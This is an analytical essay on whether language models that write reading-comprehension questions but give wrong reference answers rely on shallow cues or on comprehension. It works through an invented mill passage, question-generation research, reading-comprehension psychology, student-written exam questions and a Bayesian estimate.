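The ranking score would be 100 if the right answer were always the model's most probable one, and 50 if it were always the second most probable. Ordinary training on right answers improved the ranking but left the correlation about the same. RankAlign nearly tripled the correlation, but the model became much worse at answering. This loss is not inevitable, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that RankAlign had little effect on the accuracy of answers from two Llama models. The 99.9% approval rate is weak evidence that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, because every answer in this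 test was right and the training had included only "Yes" replies.

Training that rewards agreement between a model's answers and its judgments can make the model more consistent without improving its understanding, so its consistency becomes weaker evidence that its answers are right. When a model checks its own answer key, the check works only if the model sometimes rejects an answer that it would itself give. After this training, a model that wrongly answers "Vera Holt" is more likely to approve that answer and leave the mistake in the quiz.

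## Shallow cues and comprehension defined

Šindelář and Bojar suspected that the models had formed their questions from shallow cues "rather than processing the underlying meaning of the material". They didn't define either process, and without definitions almost any quiz could be consistent with both.

A shallow cue is a feature of wording, position or format that often accompanies a correct output but doesn't depend on what the text says. For example, a reader who has understood nothing can often answer a "who" question correctly by picking a name. Comprehension is having and using a representation of what the text says, so that answers change when the meaning changes.

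The two explanations, defined this way, make different predictions. Suppose the second sentence of the mill passage were "She had run it for him for nine years, and he sold it to pay a debt." Most of the words are the same, but now Vera Holt ran the mill before 1911. A model that comprehends the passage should change its answer from "her brother" to "Vera Holt", while a model that picks the only name in the passage will answer "Vera Holt" both times and be right the second time only by luck.

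Rewording the passage without changing its meaning should have the opposite effect. If the first sentence became "Her brother sold the mill to Vera Holt in 1911", a model that comprehends the passage should still answer Vera Holt, while a model that picks the first person mentioned would switch to her brother.

A model could also use both shallow cues and comprehension. It might write a question from surface features and then work out the answer by understanding the text, or use a cue for one question in a quiz and not for the next. People do this too. It therefore makes more sense to ask how a model produced a particular question or answer than which kind of model it is.

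### Cues for writing and answering questions

The table shows four cues that a question writer could use on the mill passage.

| Cue | Question | Does the passage answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence and replace a phrase with a question word | Who bought the mill from her brother in 1911? | Yes: Vera Holt |
| Reuse the text's words in a new combination | How long did Vera Holt run the mill? | No: the nine years are her brother's |
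| Pick a name or date and ask about it | What happened in 1911? | Yes, though the question is vague |
| Follow stock exam phrasing | What were the main consequences of the sale? | No |

All four questions are well-formed, and someone skimming the quiz would probably accept them. The second is the most troublesome. The passage contains the words "Vera Holt", "run" and "mill", along with a length of time, so "nine years" looks like the right answer. A teacher would have to reread the passage to notice that nobody knows how long Vera Holt ran the mill, or whether she ran it at all.

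A model can write a stock question while relying even less on the text, because "What were the main consequences of…?" suits any event. Šindelář and Bojar hoped to rule out this kind of imitation by using arbitrary material. It is hard to rule out completely, since almost every text mentions some event, person or date that fits a familiar question.

Answering questions has its own shallow cues. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020) describes several and trains a separate model on each to find which questions can be answered from that cue alone. One model gets only the question word, another gets only the sentence most similar to the question, and a third gets the passage without the question and can pick the most prominent person or thing.

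For the question "Who ran the mill before 1911?", all three cues favour the wrong answer, "Vera Holt", so checking them against each other wouldn't help.

### Why well-formed questions are cheap

A program can write grammatical questions with no representation of what a text means. In *Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation*, Lewis, Denoyer and Riedel (2019) compared several ways of turning statements into questions so that they could train a question-answering model without paying people to write the training questions. One method was rule-based software that other researchers had published in 2010.

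Such a rule works on the first sentence of the mill passage as follows:

1. Choose a phrase to be the answer, such as "1911", and label its type, in this case a date.
2. Remove the phrase, which leaves "Vera Holt bought the mill from her brother in ___".
3. Choose a question word to match the type. A date gets "when", a person "who" and a place "where".
4. Put the question word at the front and drop the stranded "in".
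5. Add "did" after the question word and change "bought" to "buy".

The result is "When did Vera Holt buy the mill from her brother?", with the answer "1911". If the program removes "Vera Holt" instead, it can skip the last two steps, because "who" replaces the subject.

The program needs some grammatical information, including which words form the subject and what the base form of "bought" is, but it doesn't need the meaning of "bought". Given "Vera Holt blicked the mill from her brother in 1911", where "blicked" is a made-up verb, the same steps produce "When did Vera Holt blick the mill from her brother?" The answer, "1911", is still correct.

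The 2010 software applies many such rules to produce a large number of candidate questions, then ranks them. Lewis and colleagues also trained a neural network to turn sentences with blanks into questions, much as a translation system turns French into English. It learned from five million sentences with blanks and five million questions from the web, with no sentence matched to a question.

To estimate how many of the questions were well-formed, they trained a classifier on the queries that Faruqui and Das had collected and labelled.

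| Source of the questions | Classified as well-formed |
|---|---|
| People (the SQuAD dataset) | 92.3% |
| Neural system, with extra language-model training | 78.5% |
| Rule-based software | 75.6% |
| Neural system | 68.0% |
| Scrambled sentences with a question word in front | 2.7% |

The classifier agreed with human labels only 80.9% of the time, so the small differences in the middle of the table don't mean much. It also rates each question without the source text. For example, the neural system turned a sentence about an average household size of 2.30 into an unrelated question about how much a certain kind of engineering technician in Suffolk earns, which the classifier would probably rate as well-formed. Lewis and colleagues attribute such cases to common patterns in the web questions the system learned from, so this is an extreme case of stock phrasing.

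Training on badly formed questions also did surprisingly little harm. A question-answering model trained on the scrambled sentences scored 46.1 on human-written questions (F1, out of 100), compared with 47.8 for the best neural system. The researchers suggest that matching words between question and passage is enough to do well on SQuAD, so it may matter less whether the training questions sound natural.

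Language models have since made good form even easier to produce. Šindelář and Bojar had listed fluency among their requirements, but didn't have to test for it because nearly all the systems wrote fluent text. *LLMs in the Classroom* (Witsken, Crk and Gultepe, 2025) gives an example of a flaw that fluency can hide. An instructor asked ChatGPT for a multiple-choice question on how many disk operations a computer needs to find a certain file's record. The question listed its assumptions carefully and looked fine at first. When the instructor worked out the solution, however, the question proved to be missing necessary assumptions, so several answers were defensible, and some of those weren't among the options. A later version that passed specified which record was already in memory.

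### Why a shallow method can produce right answers

The rule-based program makes a question by removing a phrase, and that phrase is the answer, so the program gets a correct reference answer without understanding anything. This complicates the argument that poor answers are a sign of questions written from shallow cues, because the shallowest method produces correct answers.

A shallow method that writes the question first has no such phrase to keep, so it must find an answer afterwards using only shallow cues.

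| Method | On the mill passage | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, answer-first | Removes "Vera Holt" and asks who bought the mill from her brother in 1911 | Right |
| Shallow, question-first | Asks who ran the mill before 1911, then picks the only name | Often wrong |
| Comprehension, in either order | Works out that the brother ran the mill until the sale | Right, apart from slips |

Poor reference answers suggest shallow cues only if the model wrote its questions before the answers. A model may also have relied on shallow cues when its reference answers are good, because it may have copied a sentence from the text, removed a phrase to make the question, and used that phrase as the answer.

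The prediction that the answers will be right has exceptions, because a rule may extract a clause from a sentence that denies it. Given the sentence "The neighbours wrongly believed that Vera Holt ran the mill in 1905", a program that keeps only the last clause would ask "Who ran the mill in 1905?" and give the answer "Vera Holt". Lewis and colleagues used extracted clauses because they lead to shorter, more precise questions.

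A neural generator can also change the question so much that the answer no longer fits, which Lewis and colleagues call semantic drift. One of their sentences was about joining the Reform Party in the 1990s to protest against a gun registry. Their neural system first chose "the Reform Party" as the answer, then generated a question asking who joined in the 1990s to protest against the registry. The question is readable, but the reference answer is wrong because the right answer is whoever joined the party. The prediction is therefore firm for a rule that only moves words around, but weaker for a language model that rewrites the sentence freely.

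### How closely generated questions follow the text

If models form questions from surface features, their questions should share many words with the text. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, measured this with a simple ratio:

overlap = words in the question that also appear in the text / all words in the question

Three of the six words in "Who ran the mill before 1911?" are in the passage, so the question's overlap is 0.50. "Who bought the mill from her brother in 1911?" scores 0.89, because only "who" is new. The unanswerable "How long did Vera Holt run the mill?" scores 0.63, higher than the score of the good question it resembles.

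Shinoda and colleagues compared questions from four question generators with SQuAD, the human-written questions used to train them. All four generators' questions had more overlap than the training questions. For one passage, a person had asked in what other arena, aside from recreational use, iPods had found use (overlap 0.29). A generator asked "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?" (0.64), which closely follows the sentence containing the answer.

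They think the cause is that developers scored such systems by how many words and phrases a generated question shared with the human one. Human questions on SQuAD already borrow a lot from the text, so a system that copies freely tends to score well. Lewis and colleagues' system also copies heavily. On average, a single unbroken run of words from the text made up 56.9% of each question it generated, compared with 46.1% for human-written questions.

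All four generators were recurrent neural networks, an older design than today's language models. There is some evidence that newer models have the same tendency. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write questions and answers for the passages in four datasets. The generated versions shared more word sequences with the passages than the human versions did, since people were more likely to rephrase.

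The result was reversed for position, which is as much a shallow cue as wording. The model drew its questions and answers from many parts of the text, while people overwhelmingly asked about things near the beginning, perhaps to save time.

*IntelliAsk* (2026) reports that 55% of the words in Qwen2.5-32B's questions about research papers came from the first page of the paper. The share was relatively low for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and human reviewers. Stronger models may therefore rely less on the opening of a text, although some overlap is expected, because the first page contains the abstract and any sensible question about a paper will reuse some of its terms.

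*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) has more indirect evidence. It compares 1,851 questions that Gemini Notebook generated from a university's documents with 322 queries collected from students. A search method based on matching words helped find the right document for the generated questions, but not for the students' queries. This would be expected if the generated questions reused the documents' wording. The generated questions were also more than twice as long, averaging 15.7 words to the students' 6.8, which gave the search method more words to match.

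A prompt can reduce how much wording a model borrows from the source text. In *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), which concerns search queries rather than exam questions, the prompt included an instruction to avoid names and rare words from the source document. Few names and dates then leaked into the queries (1.7% to 6.4%, depending on the task). On three of four tasks, the overlap in wording was about as low as in a benchmark designed to have indirect queries. High overlap may therefore reflect models' default behavior more than a limit on what they can do. Developers can also encourage overlap, as the LLMinds team did by sorting questions partly by shared vocabulary.

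Word overlap doesn't show whether a model understood the text. A teacher who wants to be clear will reuse the words "mill" and "1911", and a model could swap in synonyms without understanding the sentence. Shinoda and colleagues wrote a program that replaced words in existing questions with random synonyms from a dictionary. This reduced the overlap but also made the English worse, turning "How many documents remain classified?" into "How many text file remain classified?"

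### Levels of comprehension

Psychologists who study reading treat comprehension as a matter of degree. The standard account, from van Dijk and Kintsch in 1983, distinguishes the wording of a text, the propositions it states and the situation it describes. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024) write in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs* that the distinction between propositions and situation has profoundly influenced the field for four decades.

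At the level of wording, a reader represents the exact words and their grammar. Graesser and Zwaan note that people usually keep this only for the clause they are reading. A language model has the whole passage in its prompt and can copy from any part of it, so good recall of the wording is even weaker evidence of comprehension in a model than in a person.

The next level is the textbase, which contains what the text states, independent of its wording. For the mill passage, it would include that Vera Holt bought the mill, that the brother ran it for nine years, and that he sold it to pay a debt. Building it requires a few small inferences, most importantly that "He" refers to the brother.

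The highest level is the situation model. The psychologist Gernsbacher quotes van Dijk and Kintsch's original definition of it as "the cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons", and in general the situation, that a text is about. Readers build it by combining the text with what they already know. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson describe a turtle sitting on a log while a fish swims under the log. Most readers see at once that the turtle is above the fish, though this isn't stated in the text.

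| Level | What the reader has from the mill passage | A question this is enough to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The words "Vera Holt bought the mill from her brother in 1911" | Who bought the mill from her brother in 1911? |
| Propositions (textbase) | The brother ran the mill for nine years | How long did the brother run the mill? |
| Situation (situation model) | The brother had the mill from about 1902 until the sale, and then Vera Holt had it | Who was running the mill in 1905? |

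The year 1905 isn't in the passage. To answer the last question, a reader has to count back nine years from the sale and know that people normally run a business before selling it.

In an example from Kintsch and Rawson, a textbook explains that blood flows from the upper chambers of the heart into the lower ones through valves that open in only one direction. A reader with a correct textbase could repeat this and say that it was about valves, but couldn't make correct inferences about how the heart works without connecting it to the layout of the heart. Kintsch and Rawson call comprehension that stops at the textbase "shallow". Such a reader is not relying on shallow cues as defined here, because a correct textbase would still change if the text said that the valves opened in both directions.

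People also vary within a level. *Visuospatial working memory and the construction of a spatial situation model* notes that listeners don't always build a complete model of where things are. Kintsch and Rawson also caution that the levels are convenient names for kinds of information, which the mind doesn't necessarily store separately. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) report that many researchers had come to equate understanding a text with building a coherent situation model. By that stricter standard, someone who knows how long the brother ran the mill but can't say who had it in 1905 hasn't understood the passage.

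A model's wrong answer can come from a failure at any level. A model that answers "Vera Holt" to "Who ran the mill before 1911?" may have matched words, taken "He" to refer to someone other than the brother, or got every proposition right but lost track of the order of events. All three errors produce the same answer, but only word matching is reliance on a shallow cue.

Writing a question can also require a lower level of comprehension than answering it. To write "Who ran the mill before 1911?", a model needs to detect only that somebody ran the mill and that something changed in 1911, not work out who "He" is. Many levels lie between copying surface features and full comprehension, and a model at one of them could write good questions and answer some of them incorrectly.

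In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, Ma, Flor and Wang (2025) tested whether a model could write questions that require a particular kind of inference. They gave GPT-4o ten passages adapted from Simple English Wikipedia and asked for three types of multiple-choice question. The first type had to require readers to work out what a pronoun refers to across sentences, as the mill question does. The second had to require them to connect two statements in the text, and the third to fill a gap with general knowledge. Three experts then judged the 357 questions that GPT-4o produced.

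They rated 93.8% of the questions as good, which required the answer in the key to be fully correct and the other options to be clearly wrong. At most about 6% of the keys were faulty, far fewer than in the studies of older models. But only 42.6% of the questions tested the type of inference requested. For the pronoun questions, the prompt told GPT-4o to find a pronoun and base the question on what it refers to. This is close to answer-first generation and should make correct keys more likely.

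The low second figure shows that a good question with a right answer may not test the level of comprehension its author intended, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o failed to understand the passages. Classifying inferences is a specialist's job, and when two of the researchers independently classified 192 existing exam questions, they agreed on 86%.

### Do language models understand text?

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can understand anything. In a 2022 survey of 480 people who work on language processing (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*), 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may well have changed since.

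*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument against the view that language models comprehend text. It defines meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as objects in the world or a speaker's intentions. A system that learns only from text has access only to the language. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two stranded people exchange. The octopus can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks one of the people and that person asks for help, it can't give useful advice because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

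Others think comprehension depends on what a system can represent and do, however it learned. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for something like a situation model in two language models, BART and T5. The models read short texts in which things change, such as instructions for pouring liquids between beakers. The researchers could partly determine from the models' internal states what condition each object was in, such as whether a beaker was empty. When they altered those states, the text the models wrote next changed in the expected direction, so the models were using this information.

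This is the kind of evidence needed to show comprehension as defined here, which requires a model both to have a representation and to use it. The definition leaves open whether the model has experiences or knows what a real mill is like. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument can therefore still ask whether a model keeps track of who had the mill in 1905.

A third position is that models understand some things in some ways, but that their understanding is organised differently from ours. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review research on the internal workings of models and distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model may have a concept that connects the different ways a thing can appear, keep track of facts about the world as they change, or have found a general principle behind facts it could otherwise only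 memorise.

They also point out that a model can run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, some general and others closer to rules of thumb. If so, a model might represent the brother as the person who ran the mill and still answer "Vera Holt" because a preference for names outweighed that representation this time.

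## Whether the inconsistency shows that a model used shallow cues

Šindelář and Bojar don't spell out how they get from poor answers to shallow cues, but their reasoning seems to go like this:

1. The model's questions about the text are acceptable.
2. The same model cannot answer them from the same text.
3. Anyone who forms a question by processing the meaning of a text can answer it.
4. So the model formed its questions from shallow cues.

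If the first three claims held without exception, the model could not have formed its questions by processing the meaning of the text. That would not be enough to show that it used shallow cues, because a model can process part of the meaning. It might process nearly everything about the mill correctly and fail only to identify who "He" is. In practice, all three claims have exceptions, and the more common these are, the weaker the argument is.

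### Whether the questions were acceptable

A model can go wrong before it tries to answer, by writing a question that misstates the text, such as "How long did Vera Holt run the mill?" The passage doesn't answer this question, but someone who skims the quiz can easily miss that. If the model then gives "nine years" as the reference answer, it will seem to that reader to have written a good question and answered it incorrectly.

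*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) lists twelve kinds of fault in low-quality multiple-choice questions that models wrote for data science courses. They include relying on an incorrect assumption and having more than one defensible option. A grader who checks only whether the answer key is right could record either fault as a wrong answer.

A system that rewards difficulty can produce a large share of bad questions. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined R-Zero, a self-play system in which one copy of a model earns a reward for mathematics problems that another copy answers inconsistently. They sampled 200 problems from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether each was valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Faults included missing conditions, ambiguous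 definitions and contradictory assumptions.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps problems on which the answers partly disagree, but a badly posed problem gets inconsistent answers just as a hard one does, so neither the reward nor the filter separates the two. Only 27.64% of the problems the filter kept in the fifth round were valid.

This changes how to read the fall in correct reference answers during R-Zero's training, from 79% to 63% over three rounds, because some of the wrong answers probably belonged to problems that had no right answer. Training on invalid problems also hurt performance. Li and colleagues took a set of 1,273 problems, repaired the 507 invalid ones, and trained a model on each version. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the model trained on the original set. R-Zero uses no source text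 and pushes its question writer towards problems that are more likely to be invalid, so an ordinary quiz should have far fewer invalid questions, though it can still have some.

Pointing to bad questions doesn't do much to defend the model, though. If it writes a question about how long Vera Holt ran the mill, it has either misread the passage or never processed its meaning, and that is better evidence of shallow cues than a wrong answer to a good question would be. But this argument relies only on the bad questions, not on their mismatch with the answers.

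Some models consistently write good questions. In the study of inference questions described earlier, experts rated 93.8% of GPT-4o's reading questions as good. The organisers skimmed the 2025 quizzes and mainly compared them with one another, so nobody knows how many of the questions were answerable.

### Whether the model was unable to answer

A poor reference answer shows only that a system answered badly once, under particular conditions. Several conditions in the 2025 task could have led to poor answers even if the model had understood the text.

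| Condition | Where it applied | What could happen with the mill passage |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated input | LLMinds' simpler Teacher | The model receives only the second sentence and can't know who "He" is |
| Copied sentences as answers | LLMinds' main Teacher | The answer key has the whole sentence about the sale and doesn't pick out the brother |
| Five distinct answers | GPT-4.1-nano as Teacher | The model writes "her brother" and then has to add four more answers |
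| Question first, with no reasoning | GPT-4.1-nano as Teacher | The model commits itself to a question before working out the answer |
| Length limit | LLMinds' Student | The answer stops before it gets to the brother |
| Different models asking and answering | Any Student answering another system's questions | The model that fails didn't write the question |

The baseline prompt for GPT-4.1-nano was demanding in other ways too. It required a "challenging" question on every selected passage in a single reply, so ten passages would require fifty answers. It also banned pronouns such as "he" and suggested "one", "the author" or a proper name instead, which is awkward for a question about Vera Holt's brother, who has no name in the text. When the same model worked as a Student, its instructions were to try to answer even if the text didn't exactly answer the question, so a wrong guess doesn't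 show that the model failed to notice that the answer was missing.

The length limit and the change of model affected only the Students' answers, not the reference answers. This matters if low Student scores are taken as a sign that models can't answer questions they wrote. LLMinds capped its Student's answers at 300 tokens, and one answer printed by Sajdoková and colleagues, about grades of protective mask, breaks off at "filtering out at least". The answers came from LLaMA 7B, or from a smaller DeepSeek model when LLaMA crashed or gave no answer, and an OpenAI model then tidied them. Up to two models could have shaped a single answer, and neither may have written the question. Šindelář and Bojar also suspect that some Student submissions scored badly because their answers didn't match the question numbering.

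Psychologists have long distinguished what someone can do from how well they do it on a given occasion, since a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this distinction to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that has the ability may still fail because the task makes extra demands, because the model can't do enough computation before answering, or because one mechanism inside the network interferes with another.

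They illustrate the lack of computation with Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it produces a word. The test sentence is about putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps and having to buy larger jars because something was too big. With a few repetitions, the model favours "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more it switches to the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model's weights and the sentence are the same in both cases. A model that must write its answer key straight after the question, with no reasoning in between, could similarly have done too little computation to get the answer right.

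Extra demands seem to hurt small models most, and most of the 2025 teams used small models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested models on the same material with a more demanding and a less demanding method. One puzzle says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and asks for the price of the coat. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer, $1.50. In the other, it only had to give that answer a higher probability than a tempting wrong one. Across four kinds of task, models did worse with the more demanding method, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

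By the same method, a model that writes "Vera Holt" in its answer key might give "her brother" a higher probability when only those two answers are compared. It could also pass by luck, since there are two options. Choosing isn't always the easier task, either. West and colleagues found that models were often better at writing, and Hu and Frank suggest this could be because the wrong options in that study were deliberately hard to reject.

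These excuses need a limit, or no wrong answer could ever count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf set one by treating a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Producing five distinct answers is clearly separate from understanding a passage, but nobody has shown that this requirement made GPT-4.1-nano's answers worse. Working out who "He" refers to is part of understanding the passage, so it isn't an auxiliary demand. A model that can't do it under any conditions has failed to understand the passage, however well it writes questions.

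*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing or failing a single test doesn't establish whether a model has an ability. Anyone who discounts the model's poor answers for this reason should also be cautious about treating its good questions as proof that it understood the text.

The organisers' best reply is that the poor answers came from several systems with different designs. Weak models would explain all of these answers, while the conditions in the table require a separate explanation for each system. This reply has some force. Even the best Student averaged only 3.35 out of 5 for correctness in the manual check, so some of the models probably couldn't answer some of the questions. But a weak model might have processed the meaning incorrectly, so weakness alone doesn't show that it used shallow cues.

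### Whether understanding enough to ask is enough to answer

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that anyone who forms a question from the meaning of a text can answer it. Many questions about a text are acceptable, but each usually has one right answer, so a partial understanding is much more likely to be enough to write a question than to answer it.

Suppose a model reads a long history of the mill and gets nine facts out of ten right. It then picks facts at random and writes a question about each. To ask when the mill burned down, it only needs to notice that the text describes a fire and gives its date. Nearly all its questions will be acceptable, but about one in ten reference answers will be wrong. Now suppose the prompt asks for challenging questions, and the model picks harder parts of the text, where it gets only six facts out of ten right. About four in ten reference answers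 will be wrong, even though the model forms its questions in the same way as before.

Something similar happens when self-play systems train. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in VisPlay, which trains on questions about images, the estimated accuracy of the machine-made answers fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as the question writer got stronger. VisPlay rewards the writer most when the answering model is most uncertain, so the writer can improve at its job while the answers get worse. As with R-Zero, though, invalid questions may account for some of the fall.

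People also ask questions because they don't understand something. A reader who can't work out who "He" is might therefore ask "Who ran the mill before 1911?" That would be a good question, and it would come from trying to process the meaning of the passage. This excuse is weaker for a Teacher system than for a curious reader, because a Teacher's job is to set questions with answers. But a prompt such as "generate a question" doesn't require the model to choose one it can answer.

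### Students who write questions with wrong answers

Students who write their own exam questions are a useful test case because nobody doubts that they process meaning. Many universities use PeerWise, an online tool where students post multiple-choice questions, with answers and explanations, for their classmates to try.

*Assessing the quality of a student-generated question repository* (Bates, Galloway and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 602 questions by first-year physics students at the University of Edinburgh and rejected 5% as incorrect or seriously flawed. Other students had already pointed out the mistake in more than half of the rejected questions. The paper also cites a study of 107 biomedical students in which over 90% of questions were correct.

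A similar study in chemistry separates the question from the answer more clearly. Galloway and Burns (2014), in *Doing it for themselves*, sampled 420 student-written questions at the University of Nottingham and judged nearly all of them coherent, but in 4% the student had marked a wrong answer as correct. These students had done what Šindelář and Bojar found so surprising in a language model. Huang, Hancock and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting student-authored questions for summative assessments*, summarize the physics and chemistry results together as about 5% "fundamentally incorrect".

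Teachers make such mistakes too. *Development of a competency-based formative progress test with student-generated MCQs* describes a medical test of 144 questions, 26 written by instructors and the rest by students. After the test, reviewers checked the 31 questions with unusual results and accepted a second answer for five of them, three written by students and two by instructors. They also dropped four student questions. The numbers are too small to show which group was more careful, and the check would have missed any error that left the results looking normal.

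So someone can process the meaning of the material and still fail to answer their own question about it. But only 4% or 5% of the students' answers were wrong, compared with a quarter of Llama-3-8B's reference answers and roughly two fifths of GPT-3's outputs for its own valid tasks. If ordinary slips were the only problem, the models should have done better.

The difficulty of the questions doesn't seem enough to explain the inconsistency either. Bates and colleagues encouraged students to write questions just beyond their current understanding, yet only 5% of the questions were seriously wrong.

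The students had large advantages. The physics students had 90 minutes of class time on how to write good questions, and typically spent one to two hours on each question and its solution. The prompts for the 2025 baseline gave a model a page of instructions and one example. The marking may also have been lenient, because Bates and colleagues could not work through every numerical solution and accepted questions that were "most likely" correct. The students also wrote about a whole course they had been studying for months, so their task differed from writing about an unfamiliar passage.

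A comparison of grammar skills shows how much such advantages can matter. Millière and Rathkopf recount that people did better than models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Nobody seems to have made an equally fair comparison for question writing, so the gap between 5% and 25% gives only a rough idea of how unusual the models' errors are.

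### Why writing a question can demand more than answering it

Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, give a reason to expect asking to be harder than answering, contrary to what the objections so far assume. A question-answering model is normally trained to give the right answer, so once a single clue makes that answer likely, training does little to teach it anything else from the example. If it sees many photographs with the question "What colour is the grass?", it can learn to answer "green" without using the photographs. A model trained to produce the question must predict every word, including "grass", so it has to learn something about what is in the picture.

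Lewis and Fan built a model that answers questions by working out how well each possible answer would explain the question. It picks the answer with the highest value of:

P(answer | text) × P(question | answer, text)

For the mill passage, the first factor might favour "Vera Holt", because hers is the only name. The second factor should favour "her brother", because someone asking about the brother is more likely to use the words "ran" and "before 1911". During training, the model learns to make both factors high for real questions and answers. The probability of a question is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the model can't do well by accounting for only one word.

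To test whether this prevents reliance on shallow cues, they built training sets in which a shallow cue always worked. Each set had roughly a thousand of the human-written SQuAD questions. Every answer was a number, a date or a person, and the passage contained only one thing of that type, so a model could get every training question right by, for example, picking the only date. The test passages contained several candidates, so this would often fail. The table shows the F1 scores on the test questions, out of 100. BiDAF and QANet are ordinary question-answering models.

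| Method | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first candidate of the right type | 35.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| BiDAF | 42.1 | 43.8 | 37.3 |
| QANet | 40.6 | 47.8 | 38.6 |
| Lewis and Fan's model, using only the first factor | 45.5 | 43.9 | 38.8 |
| Lewis and Fan's model | 67.6 | 72.5 | 61.9 |

The ordinary models did about as well as a method that ignores the question. The model that had to explain the question did far better, even though its training data contained the same shortcut. Its advantage was much smaller on passages with an added misleading sentence, where it scored 57.8 and the best earlier model scored 56.0. On the standard SQuAD test, it was slightly behind the best models of the time.

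More recent work supports the general idea. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, studied systems that label images and texts by modelling what the inputs for each label look like. These systems relied less on misleading features than systems that learn only to predict the label, because they model all the features of the input, not only the misleading ones.

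If writing a good question requires more understanding than answering it, a model that writes well and answers badly may have used a shallow cue while answering. It could represent the brother as the person who ran the mill when it writes the question, then pick the only name when it fills in the answer key. Šindelář and Bojar would then be right that the model used a shallow cue, but they would have attributed it to the wrong task. Their evidence of cue use, from the overlap in vocabulary between fact-checks and statements, also came from systems that were answering questions.

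This argument also has limits, because having to produce every word of a question encourages a model to use the text but doesn't guarantee that it will. Lewis and Fan's model started from the answer and had to account for questions that people had written. A model that writes its own question can choose words that require almost nothing from the text, as in "What were the main consequences of the sale?". Lewis and Fan also warn that their model can learn what questions usually look like and ignore the answer. To counter this, they trained it further to make each question more probable with the right answer than with plausible wrong ones, which raised its score on SQuAD from 80.1 to 83.7.

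### Whether shallow cues are the best explanation

The three claims hold only some of the time, so the conclusion that a model used shallow cues is best treated as an inference to the best explanation. Poor answers support that conclusion only to the extent that they are more likely if the model used shallow cues than if a rival explanation is correct.

An invented example shows how little support this can be. Let S mean that the model formed its question from shallow cues, and C that it comprehended the text but was subject to ordinary faults, such as truncated input or a confusing prompt. Suppose that the reference answer is wrong with probability 0.6 under S and 0.4 under C, and that the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand. After one wrong answer, the probability of shallow cues is:

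P(S | wrong) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

The wrong answer has moved the probability only from 50% to 60%. Someone who started at 20% would end up at about 27%.

The result depends heavily on how often a model that understands the text would still answer incorrectly. Each calculation in the table starts from even odds.

| Chance of a wrong answer under shallow cues | Chance of a wrong answer under comprehension | Probability of shallow cues after a wrong answer |
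|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 71% |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 47% |

The third row roughly reflects the assumption that a model that understood the text would make as few mistakes as the physics students. We would expect the same of a teacher, which may be why the inference seems natural.

In the last row, a wrong answer slightly lowers the probability that the model used shallow cues. This can happen because one shallow method, removing a phrase from a sentence and asking about it, usually gets the answer right. Suppose half of all shallow questions come from such a method, with a 10% error rate, and the other half have the original 60% error rate. The average is 35%, which is lower than the 40% for comprehension with ordinary faults. So someone who doesn't know whether the system chose the question or the answer first can't be sure which explanation a wrong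 answer supports.

The result also depends on which explanations we consider. Suppose a third explanation is that the model understood the text when it wrote the question but used a shallow cue to answer it, again with a 60% chance of a wrong answer. If all three are equally likely at first, a wrong answer raises the probability that the model used shallow cues to write the question from 33% to only 37.5%.

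Collecting more answers helps less than a simple calculation suggests. With the original error rates of 0.6 and 0.4, six wrong answers out of ten would put the probability of shallow cues at 69%, and sixty out of a hundred would put it above 99.9%. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that both error rates are known. A truncated document can spoil every answer about it, and a bad prompt can spoil the whole quiz. A large sample would give an accurate error rate, but a model that comprehends the text could have the same rate if its faults are worse than expected.

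The evidence would be stronger if an evaluator first ruled out the ordinary faults in the table of conditions. The evaluator could confirm that each question is answerable, then give the same model the whole text and let it reason before giving one short answer. If the model still got 60% of its own questions wrong over several attempts, those faults would explain very little of the failure.

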